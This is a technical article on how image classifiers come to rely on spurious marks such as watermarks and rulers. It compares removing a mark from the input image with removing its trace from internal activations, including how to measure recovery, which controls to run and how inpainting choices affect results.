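# Removing a Spurious Mark from the Input or from the Representation: Two Ways to Recover a Classifier's Correct Behaviour

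## How a classifier comes to rely on a mark, and the two kinds of repair

An image classifier is a program that assigns a label, such as "horse" or "melanoma", to a picture, after training on many pictures that people have labelled. Training pictures sometimes contain a mark that is irrelevant to the task but happens to accompany one of the labels, such as a ruler beside a skin lesion or a photographer's watermark. A classifier can learn to predict the label from the mark, and it then makes mistakes when the mark is missing or appears with the wrong object. Retraining on better data is one remedy, but two quicker repairs leave the trained weights unchanged. One erases the mark from the picture before the classifier processes it. The other removes the mark's trace from the numbers that the classifier computes before it produces a label. Comparing how much accuracy each repair restores also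 gives evidence about where in the classifier the mark has its effect.

### The horse and the copyright tag

The best-known case comes from PASCAL VOC 2007, a public set of 9,963 photographs that researchers used for years to compare methods of recognising twenty kinds of object. In *Analyzing Classifiers*, Bach, Montavon and colleagues (2015) used it to examine a deep neural network and a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that turns the local texture of an image into a long list of statistics and separates the classes with a linear boundary. Over all twenty classes, the network had a mean average precision (a score for ranking true members of a class above everything else) of 72.12%, against 59.99% for the Fisher vector classifier. But for the "horse" class the two were nearly level, at 81.60% and 80.45%.

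Bach and colleagues used layer-wise relevance propagation to see what those scores depended on. The method starts from the classifier's final score and divides it backwards, step by step, until every pixel has a share, which can be plotted on a heatmap. The network's relevance fell on the horse, while almost all of the Fisher vector classifier's fell on the bottom-left corner of the picture, where there was a copyright tag. *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) reports that the images came from an automatic crawl of the photo site Flickr, where horse pictures often carried such a watermark. Neither the organisers nor the contestants had noticed this.

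A heatmap only suggests a cause. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) tested the suggested cause by editing pictures. The tag appeared on about a fifth of the horse images. Removing it from one stopped the Fisher vector classifier from recognising the horse, and pasting it onto a picture of a sports car changed the classifier's answer to "horse". But removing the tag hardly changed the neural network's output.

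Lapuschkin and colleagues attribute this network's resistance largely to its earlier training on ImageNet, a much bigger and more varied image collection. The Fisher vector classifier had no such training, and it also computes separate statistics for separate regions of the image, which makes a tag in a fixed corner easy to exploit. But the neural network did classify aeroplanes partly by the padding that preprocessing had added at the image borders, usually a strip of plain blue. ImageNet also contains spurious marks. *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* (2022) reports that VGG16, a standard network trained on ImageNet, uses Chinese-character watermarks to predict "carton", and *Mark My Words* (2023) reports sensitivity to watermarks in all the ImageNet-trained networks it tested.

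### Why training favours the mark and testing misses it

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) calls such a decision rule a shortcut. A shortcut does well on test data of the same kind as the training data but fails on data that differ in some systematic way. In the paper's toy example, a network learns to tell stars from moons. The stars in the training images are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons are always in the other two corners, so nothing in the training data indicates that the network should use shape rather than position. The network learns the positions. It classifies new images with the same layout easily, but does no better than chance when the shapes move.

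Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce a loss, a number that measures how badly the predictions fit the labels. A correct prediction lowers the loss equally whether it relies on a copyright tag or on a horse. Geirhos and colleagues give two reasons why the tag may have an advantage. The usual loss function does little to drive further learning once a simple cue predicts the labels, and stochastic gradient descent, the standard procedure for adjusting weights in small steps, is biased towards simple functions.

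*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) proves something close to this in a very simple setting. Each input is a string of d entries, each plus or minus one. The true label depends on whether the first two entries differ, so a network has to combine them. The third entry is the mark, and it equals the label in all but a small fraction λ of cases. A two-layer network learns the third entry first, and exponentially fast. Once it classifies the majority of examples with a wide margin, those examples contribute little to further learning, and the weights for the true rule stay small. If λ shrinks faster than 1/log d as d grows, accuracy tends to 1 on examples where the mark agrees with the label and to 0 on examples where it disagrees. This happens even with enough data to learn the true rule if the mark were absent.

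The case of constant λ matters more for repair. Preliminary evidence from LaBonte and Muthukumar suggests that the network eventually learns the true rule as well, in a separate group of neurons, while the neurons for the mark persist. Such a network can still use the true rule when an edit removes the mark. A network of the extreme kind never learned that rule, so neither repair can restore it.

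*Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) treats parts of a network as competing strategies and concludes that training on the full dataset at every step favours shortcuts, whereas training on small random batches favours the features that matter. This may be compatible with LaBonte and Muthukumar's result, because their network trains on very large batches for a limited time, while the game-theoretic result is about the long run. We cannot tell from either result how much a large image network will rely on a given watermark.

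Nobody noticed the tag because developers usually make a test set by splitting one collection of images at random, so the tag appears on test horses as often as on training horses. In the small model above, with λ at 5%, a rule that used only the mark would score 95% on such a test. As Delzer and Bender (2026) point out in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, the images set aside for choosing between versions of a model often have the same defect, so the choice can favour the shortcut as well.

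Hinns and Martens (2025), in *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification*, found that heatmaps can reveal a network's reliance on a mark before a drop in accuracy does. They trained networks to separate horses from zebras, with a watermark on a varying share of the zebras, and tested each network on clean images and on the same images with the zebras watermarked. The watermark showed clearly in heatmaps once about 15% of training zebras carried it. Accuracy on the two test sets stayed close until 25%, where the difference was 3.6 percentage points. With larger shares of watermarked zebras, the difference rose to as much as 50 points. The network with that 50-point difference labelled every watermarked picture "zebra" and every other picture "horse", so its accuracy was 100% on the marked test set and 50% on the clean one.

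### From pixels to scores

Both repairs intervene at some point in the process that turns an image into a prediction. An image enters a network as a grid of numbers, normally three per pixel for red, green and blue. It then passes through a series of layers. Each layer combines the numbers from the previous one using learned weights, then applies a simple nonlinear function. A layer's outputs are called its activations, and together they form a vector, a point in a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions. The last layer produces one score per class, called a logit. The class with the highest logit is the prediction, and a standard formula, the softmax, converts the logits into probabilities. Logits are useful for studying repairs because they can change a lot before the predicted label does.

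In a convolutional network, such as VGG16 or the ResNet family, each layer slides small filters across the image and records where each filter's pattern occurs. Each activation in an early layer therefore depends only on a small neighbourhood of pixels. A watermark in the corner at first affects only the activations for that corner, and the network combines it with information from the rest of the image in deeper layers.

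A vision transformer has no such restriction. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) describes a network that cuts the image into square patches and turns each into a vector called a token. A 224 by 224 pixel image with 16 by 16 pixel patches gives 196 tokens. The network adds a class token (often written CLS), which starts the same for every image. By the end it summarises the image, and the classifier computes its scores from it. The layers alternate between attention, which moves information between tokens, and small networks that process each token separately. Every layer adds its result to each token's running total. Because attention connects all tokens from the first layer on, information about a mark can spread beyond its own patches almost at once.

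*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) introduced CLIP, which pairs an image encoder, often a vision transformer, with a text encoder. Training on captioned images brings the vector for a picture close to the vector for its caption. CLIP can then classify pictures without labelled examples for the task, which is called zero-shot classification. The user writes each class name into a sentence such as "A photo of a dog", and the scaled similarities between the picture's vector and each sentence's vector serve as the logits.

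### Where each repair acts

A network can be split at some layer into h, which is everything up to that layer, and g, which is everything after it, so that the output for an image x is g(h(x)). An input edit E masks, fills or repaints the mark, which gives g(h(E(x))), and every layer works from the changed image. An internal edit T gives g(T(h(x))), so the early layers process the original image, including the mark, and only the later layers receive something different. In *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, Anders, Weber and colleagues (2020) make one such edit by inserting a layer at the split and leaving the rest of the model unchanged.

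Removing the mark from the input requires knowing where it is in the picture and having something plausible to put in its place. Removing it from the representation requires a method for identifying how the activations encode it, since no one can find this by eye.

The simplest way to describe that trace is as a direction, a vector in activation space along which the activations shift when the mark is present. Anders and colleagues find it by collecting activations for images with and without the mark and fitting a linear boundary between the two sets. The direction is the vector perpendicular to this boundary, also known as a concept activation vector. Delzer and Bender describe an alternative based on covariance, which for a mark that is simply present or absent amounts to subtracting the average unmarked activation from the average marked one. Both sets of images should come from the same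 class. If all the marked images show horses and all the unmarked ones show cars, the direction will capture horses as well as the mark, and removing it will damage the classifier's representation of both.

A sparse autoencoder finds many directions at once, without anyone naming a concept beforehand. It is a second, smaller network trained to approximate each activation a as a sum, a ≈ b + c₁d₁ + c₂d₂ + …, where b is a constant vector, the d's are a fixed dictionary of thousands of directions, and the c's are the amounts of each direction used for a given image. Training penalises both poor reconstruction and the use of many directions, so almost all the c's are zero for any one image. Each direction in the dictionary is a sparse feature. If one of them is active mainly on images with a watermark, setting its c to zero is an internal edit. The sum never matches the activation exactly, so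 some of the mark's trace can remain in the part the sum leaves out.

Each attention layer in a transformer contains several heads working in parallel. For the class token, each head assigns a weight to every token and adds the weighted average of the transformed tokens to the running total. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, use this additive structure to write CLIP's image vector as a sum of contributions from separate heads and layers, and then look for phrases that describe each head's output. The best phrases for one head were like "A photo with the letter V", while those for other heads concerned colours, counting or places. Ablating a head means replacing its contribution with zero or with its average over many images. The decomposition covers only what a head adds directly to the final vector, not its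 influence on later layers.

### Three meanings of "correct behaviour"

A successful edit can restore correct behaviour in three senses. The most obvious is that the classifier labels marked images correctly. The second is that it is equally accurate across groups, where a group is a combination of class and mark, such as horses with the tag or cars without it. Researchers often report worst-group accuracy, which is the accuracy on the group where the classifier does worst. The third is that the classifier no longer relies on the mark, so adding or removing it does not change the output.

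Removing a mark stops a classifier from using it but doesn't always correct the classifier's answer. When the copyright tag is erased from the sports car image, the Fisher vector classifier gives the right answer again. When the tag is erased from a horse image, the classifier gets the horse wrong, because it had relied on the tag to get the right answer. The measured benefit of removing a mark therefore depends on how many test images have a mark that misleads the classifier and how many have one that happens to agree with the label.

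In Hinns and Martens's zebra experiments, a network trained with a quarter of its zebra pictures watermarked was nearly equally accurate with and without the mark, but heatmaps showed that it relied strongly on the mark. The network in the most extreme case had learned nothing about zebras, yet it labelled every picture in the marked test set correctly.

The third meaning also depends on a judgement about what the classifier ought to use. Anders and colleagues note that whether a feature is a fault or a legitimate cue often depends on expert knowledge and on what people expect of the model. A copyright tag is easy to classify as a fault, but water is harder to judge. The Fisher vector classifier recognised boats largely by the water beneath them, which worked well on the benchmark, but it labelled a shipwreck on dry land an aeroplane.

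## Setting up a fair comparison

### The same classifier and the same images

For a fair comparison, both repairs are applied to the same trained classifier, and its weights stay fixed. Retraining even the last layer for one repair would mix the effects of the edit and the training. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, has to be off so that the same image always gives the same output.

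The experimenter then collects images on which the mark misleads the classifier, such as cars with the horse photographer's copyright tag, along with a clean version of each image without the mark. The classifier labels the clean images once and the marked images three times: unedited, after the input edit, and with the internal edit. The experimenter must test both edits on the same images because some are much easier than others, and an edit tested on the easy ones would look better than it is.

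Finally, the experimenter applies both edits to unmarked images. Any accuracy lost there is collateral damage. *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (2025) uses the term more narrowly, for when an internal edit that suppresses the direction for a mark also suppresses valid concepts entangled with it. An input edit can also do damage, for example by painting over part of a lesion. Since an unmarked image has no mark to paint over, the input edit should cover a place where the mark could have been. If a repair acts only when a detector finds the mark, the detector should run on the unmarked images too, because its false alarms cause the damage.

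Images on which the mark agrees with the label are a poor substitute for unmarked ones. Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, used pictures of land birds and water birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. On pictures whose background matched the bird, accuracy fell from 98.1% to 93.0% after an input edit replaced the background. Some of this drop, which they treat as harm done by the edit, would have occurred even with a perfect edit, just as the Fisher vector classifier stopped recognising the horse when the tag was removed.

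### Planted and natural marks

A planted mark is one the experimenter adds to an ordinary image, so the original file is the true clean counterpart. *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation* (2025) describes adding small squares or diffuse noise to skin-lesion photographs and chest X-rays. The marks were correlated with the label in the training images, but they were equally common in both classes in the validation and test images, so there they carried no information about the label.

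*Ensuring Medical AI Safety* uses both planted and natural marks. The planted marks include a black circle like the edge of a microscope's view and a timestamp on images of the gut. The natural marks include rulers beside skin lesions and pacemakers in chest X-rays. Nobody has a photograph of the skin under the ruler, and there may be no X-ray of the same patient, in the same condition, without the pacemaker. The experimenter therefore has to estimate the clean image, usually by painting over the mark. Painting over the mark is itself an input edit, so if the same painted image serves as both the repair and the standard it is judged against, the input edit scores perfectly by construction.

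Composite images avoid this problem. In UrbanCars, a dataset that pastes a car and a second object onto a background, Wang and Lu removed the second object by restoring the background pixels it had covered. They had no separate image layers for Spawrious, a set of synthetic pictures of dogs in different surroundings, so they cut out each dog using two segmentation models that had to agree, generated three candidate backgrounds, and rejected any in which a detector still found an animal. They also inspected 100 pairs from each procedure by eye and revised the procedure if more than 5% failed. They completed all these checks before making the internal edits, so the results of those edits could not influence which pairs they kept.

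*AI Alignment in Medical Imaging* (2025) describes a further check, in which a second network is trained to distinguish edited images from real ones. The test used 2,500 of each and measured the AUC, the probability that the network ranks a random edited image as more likely to be edited than a random real one. A value near 0.5 means the network performs at about chance level, which is good evidence against visible traces of editing but not evidence that the painted skin looks like the skin that was under the ruler.

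Planted marks have a different weakness, which is that they may not affect a classifier the way natural ones do. In *SCAM*, Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (2025) tested this with 1,162 photographs of objects beside a sticky note, each with an unrelated handwritten word on it. They made a clean version of each photograph by covering the writing with the note's own colour, and a digital version by adding the word back in a computer font. One of OpenAI's CLIP models was 99.14% accurate on the clean pictures, 40.14% on the handwritten ones and 26.61% on the digital ones.

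Westerhoff and colleagues conclude that digital words are a reliable stand-in for real ones. For CLIP-like models that did well on the clean pictures, the digital and handwritten versions had the same outcome on about 85% of the photographs. But on average, 154 photographs misled a model only with the digital word, while 18 did so only with the handwritten one. A planted mark can therefore overstate the harm its natural equivalent does. It seems best to use planted marks for the main measurement, where having the true clean image matters most, and natural marks to check that the result carries over.

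### Recovery and the recovery gap

With the clean counterparts in hand, the benefit of an edit can be expressed as a share of the loss that the mark caused:

recovery = (accuracy after the edit − accuracy with the mark) / (accuracy on clean images − accuracy with the mark)

A recovery of 0 means the edit restored nothing, and 1 means it restored everything. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) uses the same scaling, but applies it to logits, for experiments that copy activations from one run of a language model into another.

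Suppose a classifier is right on 90% of clean images and 50% of marked ones, so the mark lowers accuracy by 40 points. The input edit raises accuracy on the marked images to 82%, and the internal edit raises it to 62%. The input edit therefore recovers (82 − 50)/40 = 0.80 of the lost accuracy, and the internal edit recovers (62 − 50)/40 = 0.30. The recovery gap is 0.80 − 0.30 = 0.50. A negative gap would mean that the internal edit restored more.

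Some published scores use a different denominator. Wang and Lu divide by the change that the input edit produces, so the input edit always scores 1. In the example above, the internal edit would then score 12/32, or about 0.38, instead of 0.30. Both scores are valid, but they cannot go in the same table because their denominators differ.

Recovery can fall below 0 or above 1. A negative value means the classifier did worse after the edit than with the mark left in place. A value above 1 means it did better than on the clean images, perhaps because the edit also removed some other misleading cue. Wang and Lu sensibly keep these values, since cutting them off at 0 and 1 would hide cases where the edit did harm.

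The ratio becomes unstable when the mark lowers accuracy only slightly. On 500 images, one more correct answer raises accuracy by 0.2 points. This changes the recovery by 0.005 if the mark lowers accuracy by 40 points, but by 0.1 if it lowers accuracy by 2 points. In the second case, ten more correct answers would raise the recovery from 0 to 1. In their image-by-image scores, Wang and Lu leave out any pair for which removing the cue lowers the logit of the predicted class by less than 0.5. Their average therefore describes only the images on which the cue matters, and a report of it should include the number of excluded pairs. When the loss in accuracy is small, reporting the accuracies without the ratio is better.

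The formula is also misleading when the mark raises accuracy. For Hinns and Martens's most extreme zebra network, an edit that removed the watermark perfectly would lower accuracy from 100% to 50%, and its recovery would be (50 − 100)/(50 − 100) = 1. The network would then behave as it does on clean images, where it is only guessing. The main comparison should therefore use marked images on which the mark points to the wrong class.

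### Why accuracy and logits can disagree

Accuracy changes only when an edit changes which class has the highest logit. Suppose the correct class's logit is 4 units above the wrong class's on a clean image and 4 units below it when the image is marked. An edit that leaves the correct class 0.2 units behind restores 3.8 of the 8 units, a logit recovery of 0.475, but the classifier still gives the wrong answer. A slightly stronger edit that puts the correct class 0.2 units ahead has a logit recovery of 0.525 and corrects the answer. If every image were like this one, recovery in accuracy would jump from 0 to 1 between two nearly identical edits.

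Sharma (2026), in *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, gives a real example, though it involves useful evidence rather than a spurious mark. Switching off one sparse feature across the whole image lowered the correct aircraft's logit by 0.098 on average, over eight features and the 50 image patches that most activated each one. No predictions changed, so someone measuring only accuracy would conclude that these features had no effect.

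Logits can mislead in the other direction. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) point out in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that an edit that only damages the network tends to make its output more uniform, which can look like an improvement when the wrong answer was ahead. In the example above, an edit that destroyed all the information and left the two logits equal would have a recovery of 0.5. Checking the two logits separately helps, because a real repair should raise the correct logit and lower the wrong one.

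Accuracy has a milder form of the same problem. If a mark lowers a two-class classifier's accuracy to 20%, a repair that only made it guess at random would raise accuracy to 50%. Heimersheim and Nanda trust the difference between logits most for finding the parts of a network that matter, and consider accuracy well suited to confirming a result. It makes sense to report both when comparing repairs, since users care about the label and the difference between logits can show partial effects.

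### Replacing the whole state

The internal edit in the worked example restored much less than the input edit. A short proof shows that in any feedforward network the mark's effect still passes through the layer where the edit was made, so this gap does not mean that most of the effect bypasses that layer.

As before, let h be the layers up to the split, g the layers after it, and E(x) the marked image x after the input edit. Suppose we run the network on E(x) and save the state at the split, h(E(x)). We then run the network on x, but replace h(x) with the saved state. The later layers compute g(h(E(x))), which is by definition the network's output for the edited image. This holds whichever layer we split at and however the mark is encoded there.

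The only condition is that the state must contain everything the later layers use. In a vision transformer, this means the running totals of all the tokens, including the class token. If a network has connections that skip over the split, the state must also include whatever those connections carry.

In the worked example, whole-state replacement would therefore give 82% at every layer, the same as the input edit. Using the states from the true clean images would give 90% at every layer. So at every layer there is an internal edit with no gap, and the complete state carries all of the mark's effect on the output. A gap of 0.50 is therefore due to the chosen internal edit, which may have left some of the mark's trace in place or removed something that the later layers needed.

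Replacing the whole state with the one from the edited image succeeds at any depth, so a large replacement is uninformative as a test. Whole-state replacement is also useless as a repair, since anyone who has the edited image can just classify it. Wang and Lu's internal edit replaces only the part of the state that corresponds to the cue's position in the image. When they enlarged that part to see whether their results depended on its size, they kept at least 10% of the positions outside it so that the edit could not become whole-state replacement.

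### Controls

An edit can change the output for reasons unrelated to the mark. All the controls except whole-state replacement repeat part of the procedure without removing the mark. Whole-state replacement has a known correct answer.

| Control | What it rules out |
|---|---|
| The input edit on a random region of equal size | Altering any region of that size would have the same effect |
| Removing a random feature or direction | Any disturbance at that layer would have the same effect |
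| The autoencoder's reconstruction with nothing removed | The effect comes from the autoencoder's imperfect copy of the activations |
| Whole-state replacement | The code edits the wrong place, or the state is incomplete |

Editing a random region, the first control, can produce a good part of the effect. When Sharma blurred the region around the patch that most activated a feature, the correct logit fell by 4.503 on average. Blurring a random region of the same picture lowered it by 1.074, almost a quarter as much. Wang and Lu average over five random regions per image, each with the same area as the cue and not overlapping it. They also use a sham edit, which replaces a background with another of the same type, such as one stretch of water with another. This changes as many pixels as the real edit but leaves the cue in place, so it measures how much of the effect comes from editing the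 picture at all.

A random feature is often a weak control because it is probably inactive on the image, in which case setting it to zero changes nothing. In Sharma's experiments, suppressing a random feature across the whole image changed the correct logit by 0.000 on average, which may be mostly because the feature was inactive. A stricter control would be a feature chosen at random from those about as active as the target. Similarly, if the control is a random direction, removing it should change the activations about as much as removing the mark's direction does.

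Even then, the size of an edit does not reliably predict its effect. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, describe a language model completing a sentence about what people speak in Turkey. Zeroing the feature that their discovery method ranked first barely changed the probability of "Turkish", while zeroing the one ranked 23rd, an edit only a quarter as large, raised it from 0.349 to 0.403. They picked this example after seeing the results, so it shows only that such cases occur. Still, it is a reason to use many random features and report the spread of their effects.

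There are two ways to deal with an autoencoder's reconstruction error. Sharma measures each effect relative to a control run in which the autoencoder reconstructs the activations with every feature left on. Guo and colleagues add back the error term, which is the part of the activation that the autoencoder failed to reproduce. Removing no features then leaves the network's output unchanged, so Sharma's control run is unnecessary. The drawback for a repair is that adding back the error term also restores any trace of the mark it contains.

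Whole-state replacement should reproduce the output for the edited image up to rounding error. If it doesn't, there is a mistake in the experiment, and the difference between the two outputs can't be interpreted until someone finds the mistake.

### Choosing settings and measuring uncertainty

An input edit has settings such as how far the mask extends beyond the mark and how to fill it. An internal edit usually has more, such as the layer, the method for finding the direction, and the number of features to remove. If the experimenter tries fifty internal edits and three input edits on the test images and reports the best of each, chance alone will favour the internal edit. The experimenter can avoid this by choosing all settings on a separate validation set and using the test images once, as Wang and Lu did. Guo and colleagues likewise chose their features on 7,063 prompts and measured the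 effects on another 1,755.

The marked and clean versions of an image must stay in the same set. Otherwise the settings may be tuned to images that later appear in the test. The validation set should also contain enough images on which the mark misleads the classifier, because a set in which the mark nearly always agrees with the label will favour edits that leave the mark alone.

The gap also needs a confidence interval, which should account for both edits being tested on the same images. Suppose the accuracies of 82% and 62% come from 500 images, with 300 classified correctly under both edits, 110 only under the input edit and 10 only under the internal edit. The standard error of the 20-point difference is then 2.0 points, compared with 2.8 points if the two accuracies came from separate sets of 500 images. If the 40-point loss were known exactly, the 95% interval for the gap would run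 from 0.40 to 0.60.

In practice the loss is an estimate too, so the simplest method is a paired bootstrap. The experimenter draws 500 images at random from the 500, with repeats allowed, and keeps all four results for each image together: clean, marked, after the input edit and after the internal edit. The experimenter repeats this several thousand times, computes the gap for each draw, and discards the lowest and highest 2.5% to get the interval. Wang and Lu use 10,000 draws for their image-level scores. Some of their pictures appear twice in the data, once for the background and once for the second object, and they draw these together because two results from one picture are not independent. If the mark does so little harm that some draws show no loss, the interval will be very wide or undefined, and the data cannot support a recovery score.

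## Removing the mark from the input

To remove a mark from an image, someone has to find it, decide how much of its surroundings to mask, fill the hole, and check that the old mark is gone and the fill has not added a new one. Most of the practical evidence comes from skin images and ultrasound scans, because clinicians often leave rulers, ink and text in them.

Some studies edit each new image just before a fixed classifier labels it. Others edit the training images and then train a new classifier. Both use the same masks and fills, but only editing at test time is directly comparable with an internal edit.

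### Finding the mark

The most reliable masks come from people. Wegley, Hoog and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Artifact-Free Dermoscopy*, made masks for ISIC 2019, a public set of 25,331 skin-lesion photographs taken through a dermatoscope, a magnifier for examining skin. They found dark corners from the round lens in 9,187 images, rulers in 3,445 and ink in 621. Annotators traced the ink with a brush tool. For dark corners, they fitted a circle around all the unaffected skin and masked everything outside it. The segmentation network ChimeraNet drew the masks for hair and rulers, and people corrected them where necessary.

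On a related dataset, ChimeraNet classified 98.23% of pixels correctly, but its Jaccard index was only 0.65. This index, or intersection over union, is the area shared by the predicted and true masks divided by the area covered by at least one of them. Hairs take up so little of an image that a network could classify nearly every pixel correctly without finding one. The Jaccard index therefore better indicates whether a mask will cover the mark.

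A simple rule can be enough when all the marks look alike. Mikolaj, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Removing confounding information from fetal ultrasound images*, used scans on which clinicians had typed labels and placed calipers, which mark where they took a measurement. In the training images, the labels and calipers over the anatomy were always yellow, so a colour threshold found them. Grey and blue text near the edge needed separate rules. A threshold for yellow would miss text from a machine that writes in white, and text in varying colours needs a text detector.

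If nobody has drawn masks, a heatmap of the classifier's evidence can help locate the area to edit. Attia and Mukherjee (2026), in *CAMEO*, used such heatmaps to separate skin lesions from the surrounding skin so that they could repaint the skin. Their masks had an average intersection over union of 0.42 with outlines drawn by dermatologists. Segment Anything, a general-purpose segmentation model, scores about 0.16 on this task without the lesion's location as input. A version fine-tuned on skin lesions and given the location scores 0.785.

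The maps were also unstable. When Attia and Mukherjee added noise too faint for a person to notice, the map changed substantially for 744 of 3,000 images. Rulers in the upper right corner attracted so much of the attribution that the researchers set that part of every map to zero by hand. A map that highlights a ruler is useful for finding it but much less useful for deciding which pixels are safe to paint over, because the map comes from the same classifier that relies on the wrong evidence.

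### How far the mask should extend

A mask that only just fits the mark is usually too small. In *Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models*, Nauta, Walsh and colleagues (2021) studied the coloured calibration patches that lie beside many lesions in the ISIC archive. In the images they retrieved, 8,973 of the 19,298 benign ones had a patch, and none of the 2,506 malignant ones did. The masks they took from an earlier study sometimes left part of the patch uncovered. An inpainting program fills a hole using the pixels around it, so it could have painted the patch back in from the uncovered part. To prevent this, the researchers widened each mask by about four pixels on every side.

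Mikolaj and colleagues widened their masks by one pixel, which also joined neighbouring pieces of text. The right margin depends on the image resolution and on what lies next to the mark. Removing four extra pixels does little harm on healthy skin, but at a lesion's border it may remove evidence that the classifier needs. Wegley and colleagues had to correct some dark-corner masks that cut into usable skin and others that missed part of the shadow. The measurement is worth repeating with different masks, as Wang and Lu did on bird photographs with shrunken, enlarged, shifted and incomplete ones.

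Cropping avoids the need for a fill. *Quantifying acceptable artefact ranges for dermatologic classification algorithms* describes cropping ISIC images by hand, with a margin around the lesion no wider than the lesion itself, to exclude coloured disks, rulers and ink where possible. But cropping makes the lesion larger in the resized image and can't remove a mark that touches the lesion.

### Filling the hole

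Classical inpainting computes the missing pixels from the pixels around the hole. Generative inpainting uses a network that has learned from many pictures what usually belongs there. Simpler methods take less computation: filling the hole with a constant colour, filling it with the local average plus some noise, or blurring the region.

| Fill | What can remain of the mark | What the fill can add |
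|---|---|---|
| Black or grey | Its outline and position | A flat shape that resembles some other object |
| Local average with noise | A faint outline | A patch without natural texture |
| Blur | Its colours and rough shape | An area that looks out of focus |
| Classical inpainting | Colour from any uncovered edge | Smears, especially in large holes |
| Generative inpainting | The mark itself, if the network redraws it | Plausible detail that was never there |

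Agarwal and Nguyen (2019), in *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*, measured how recognisable an object remains after different fills. They masked the bird in each of 1,000 photographs and tested the filled images on Inception-v3, a standard ImageNet classifier that had classified 92.3% of the originals correctly. It still named the correct bird in 26.4% of the blurred images, 13.3% of the greyed ones, 8.9% of the inpainted ones and 4.4% of those filled with random noise.

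Blur did worst because it leaves a bird's colours and general shape in place. When Agarwal and Nguyen blurred a separate set of 2,000 pictures entirely, the classifier's average confidence in the original class was still 0.32. The rest of the ranking is harder to interpret. Some birds are probably recognisable from their habitat, so even a perfect removal might not bring accuracy down to chance. Noise may have scored lower than inpainting because it disrupted the classifier, not because it removed more of the bird. Unnatural fills can disrupt a classifier in this way. In one of Agarwal and Nguyen's examples, greying out pieces of the background lowered the probability of "freight car" from 0.832 to 0.003, although the car was still there.

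Inpainting has improved a great deal since then, but one of their observations still matters when the spurious mark is the background. Their inpainter could fill in a plausible background where a bird had been, but when they masked the background and kept the bird, it covered the masked area with feathers and beaks.

A fill that closely matches the original picture can still confuse a classifier. Black, Keshavarz and Souvenir, in *Evaluation of Image Inpainting for Classification and Retrieval*, covered parts of 5,000 scene photographs with small rectangles and filled them by eight methods. They compared each result with the original using structural similarity, a score that equals 1 for identical images. They also recorded how often a ResNet-18 classifier had the correct scene among its five best guesses, which was 82.1% of the time for the originals. With 40% of the image covered, three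 of the methods compare as follows:

| Fill | Structural similarity | Correct scene in the top five |
|---|---|---|
| None (rectangles left solid) | not reported | 24.4% |
| Navier–Stokes (classical) | 0.747 | 60.1% |
| PIC-Net (learned) | 0.660 | 71.3% |
| DF-Net (learned) | 0.751 | 79.5% |

Navier–Stokes inpainting uses equations from fluid dynamics to extend the surrounding colours into the hole. It matched the originals about as well as DF-Net did, but its accuracy was 19 points lower. PIC-Net also had higher accuracy than Navier–Stokes, although it matched the originals much less closely. This is probably because classical methods produce smooth areas where the classifier needs texture. Among the six learned methods, however, similarity to the originals predicted accuracy fairly well (r² = 0.737).

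The fills ranked differently on another task. When Black and colleagues filled person-shaped holes in photographs of hotel rooms, the correct hotel came first 13.2% of the time with Navier–Stokes and 14.1% with DF-Net. With PIC-Net it came first 8.2% of the time, which was worse than leaving the solid mask in place (11.0%). The only safe way to choose a fill is to test it on the classifier and type of mask in question.

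### When the mask itself becomes evidence

Masking can change a prediction even when the hidden content is irrelevant. Balasubramanian and Feizi, in *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks*, trace this missingness bias to the mask's colour and shape. Scattered black squares make a ResNet more likely to predict "maze" or "crossword". A prairie grouse behind a black mask is often classified as a black grouse. A mask cut exactly to the outline of a pair of sunglasses keeps their shape, which can still reveal the object to the classifier.

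To isolate the effect of shape, Balasubramanian and Feizi cut the mask into quarters and moved each quarter to the opposite corner. This keeps the masked area and colour the same but removes the outline and usually uncovers parts of the object, so accuracy should rise sharply. With black and grey masks, it rose much less than expected for classes such as sunglasses and obelisks, which suggests that the intact outline had been helping the classifier. The same control would work for a mark such as a ruler or a caliper. If scrambling the mask changes the prediction, the fill has left usable information about the mark.

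Layer masking applies the mask again at every layer of a convolutional network. Before each layer, it pads the edge of the hole with averages of the neighbouring values, so the network never processes a large block of artificial colour. A ResNet-50 using layer masking was still more than 70% accurate on ImageNet with half of each image removed in random squares. The method belongs with the input edits in a comparison, even though it changes activations, because a person still has to locate the mark in the picture and the aim is an output that depends only on the unmasked pixels.

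For vision transformers, *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers (2025)* recommends the simpler method of discarding the tokens for the masked patches, which leaves no hole to fill. However, this removes whole patches, including any part of the lesion that shares a patch with the ruler. The remaining tokens also encode their positions, so the outline of the gap is still available in principle.

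### Checking the result

Nauta and colleagues trained their inpainting network only on patch-free images, so it could not learn to reproduce patches. To check the inpainting, they masked a random ellipse in images without patches, inpainted it, and compared the classifier's output before and after. A good fill should barely change the output, since it replaces only ordinary skin.

Another quick check is to subtract the edited image from the original, which reveals unintended changes made by many current generative tools. A latent diffusion model compresses the whole image, fills the masked area in the compressed version, and then decodes everything. Nebioglu, Bilgiç and Popescu (2026), in *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts*, show that this slightly alters pixels far from the mask, mainly by weakening fine detail. They attribute 97% of the change in the background to compression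 and decoding.

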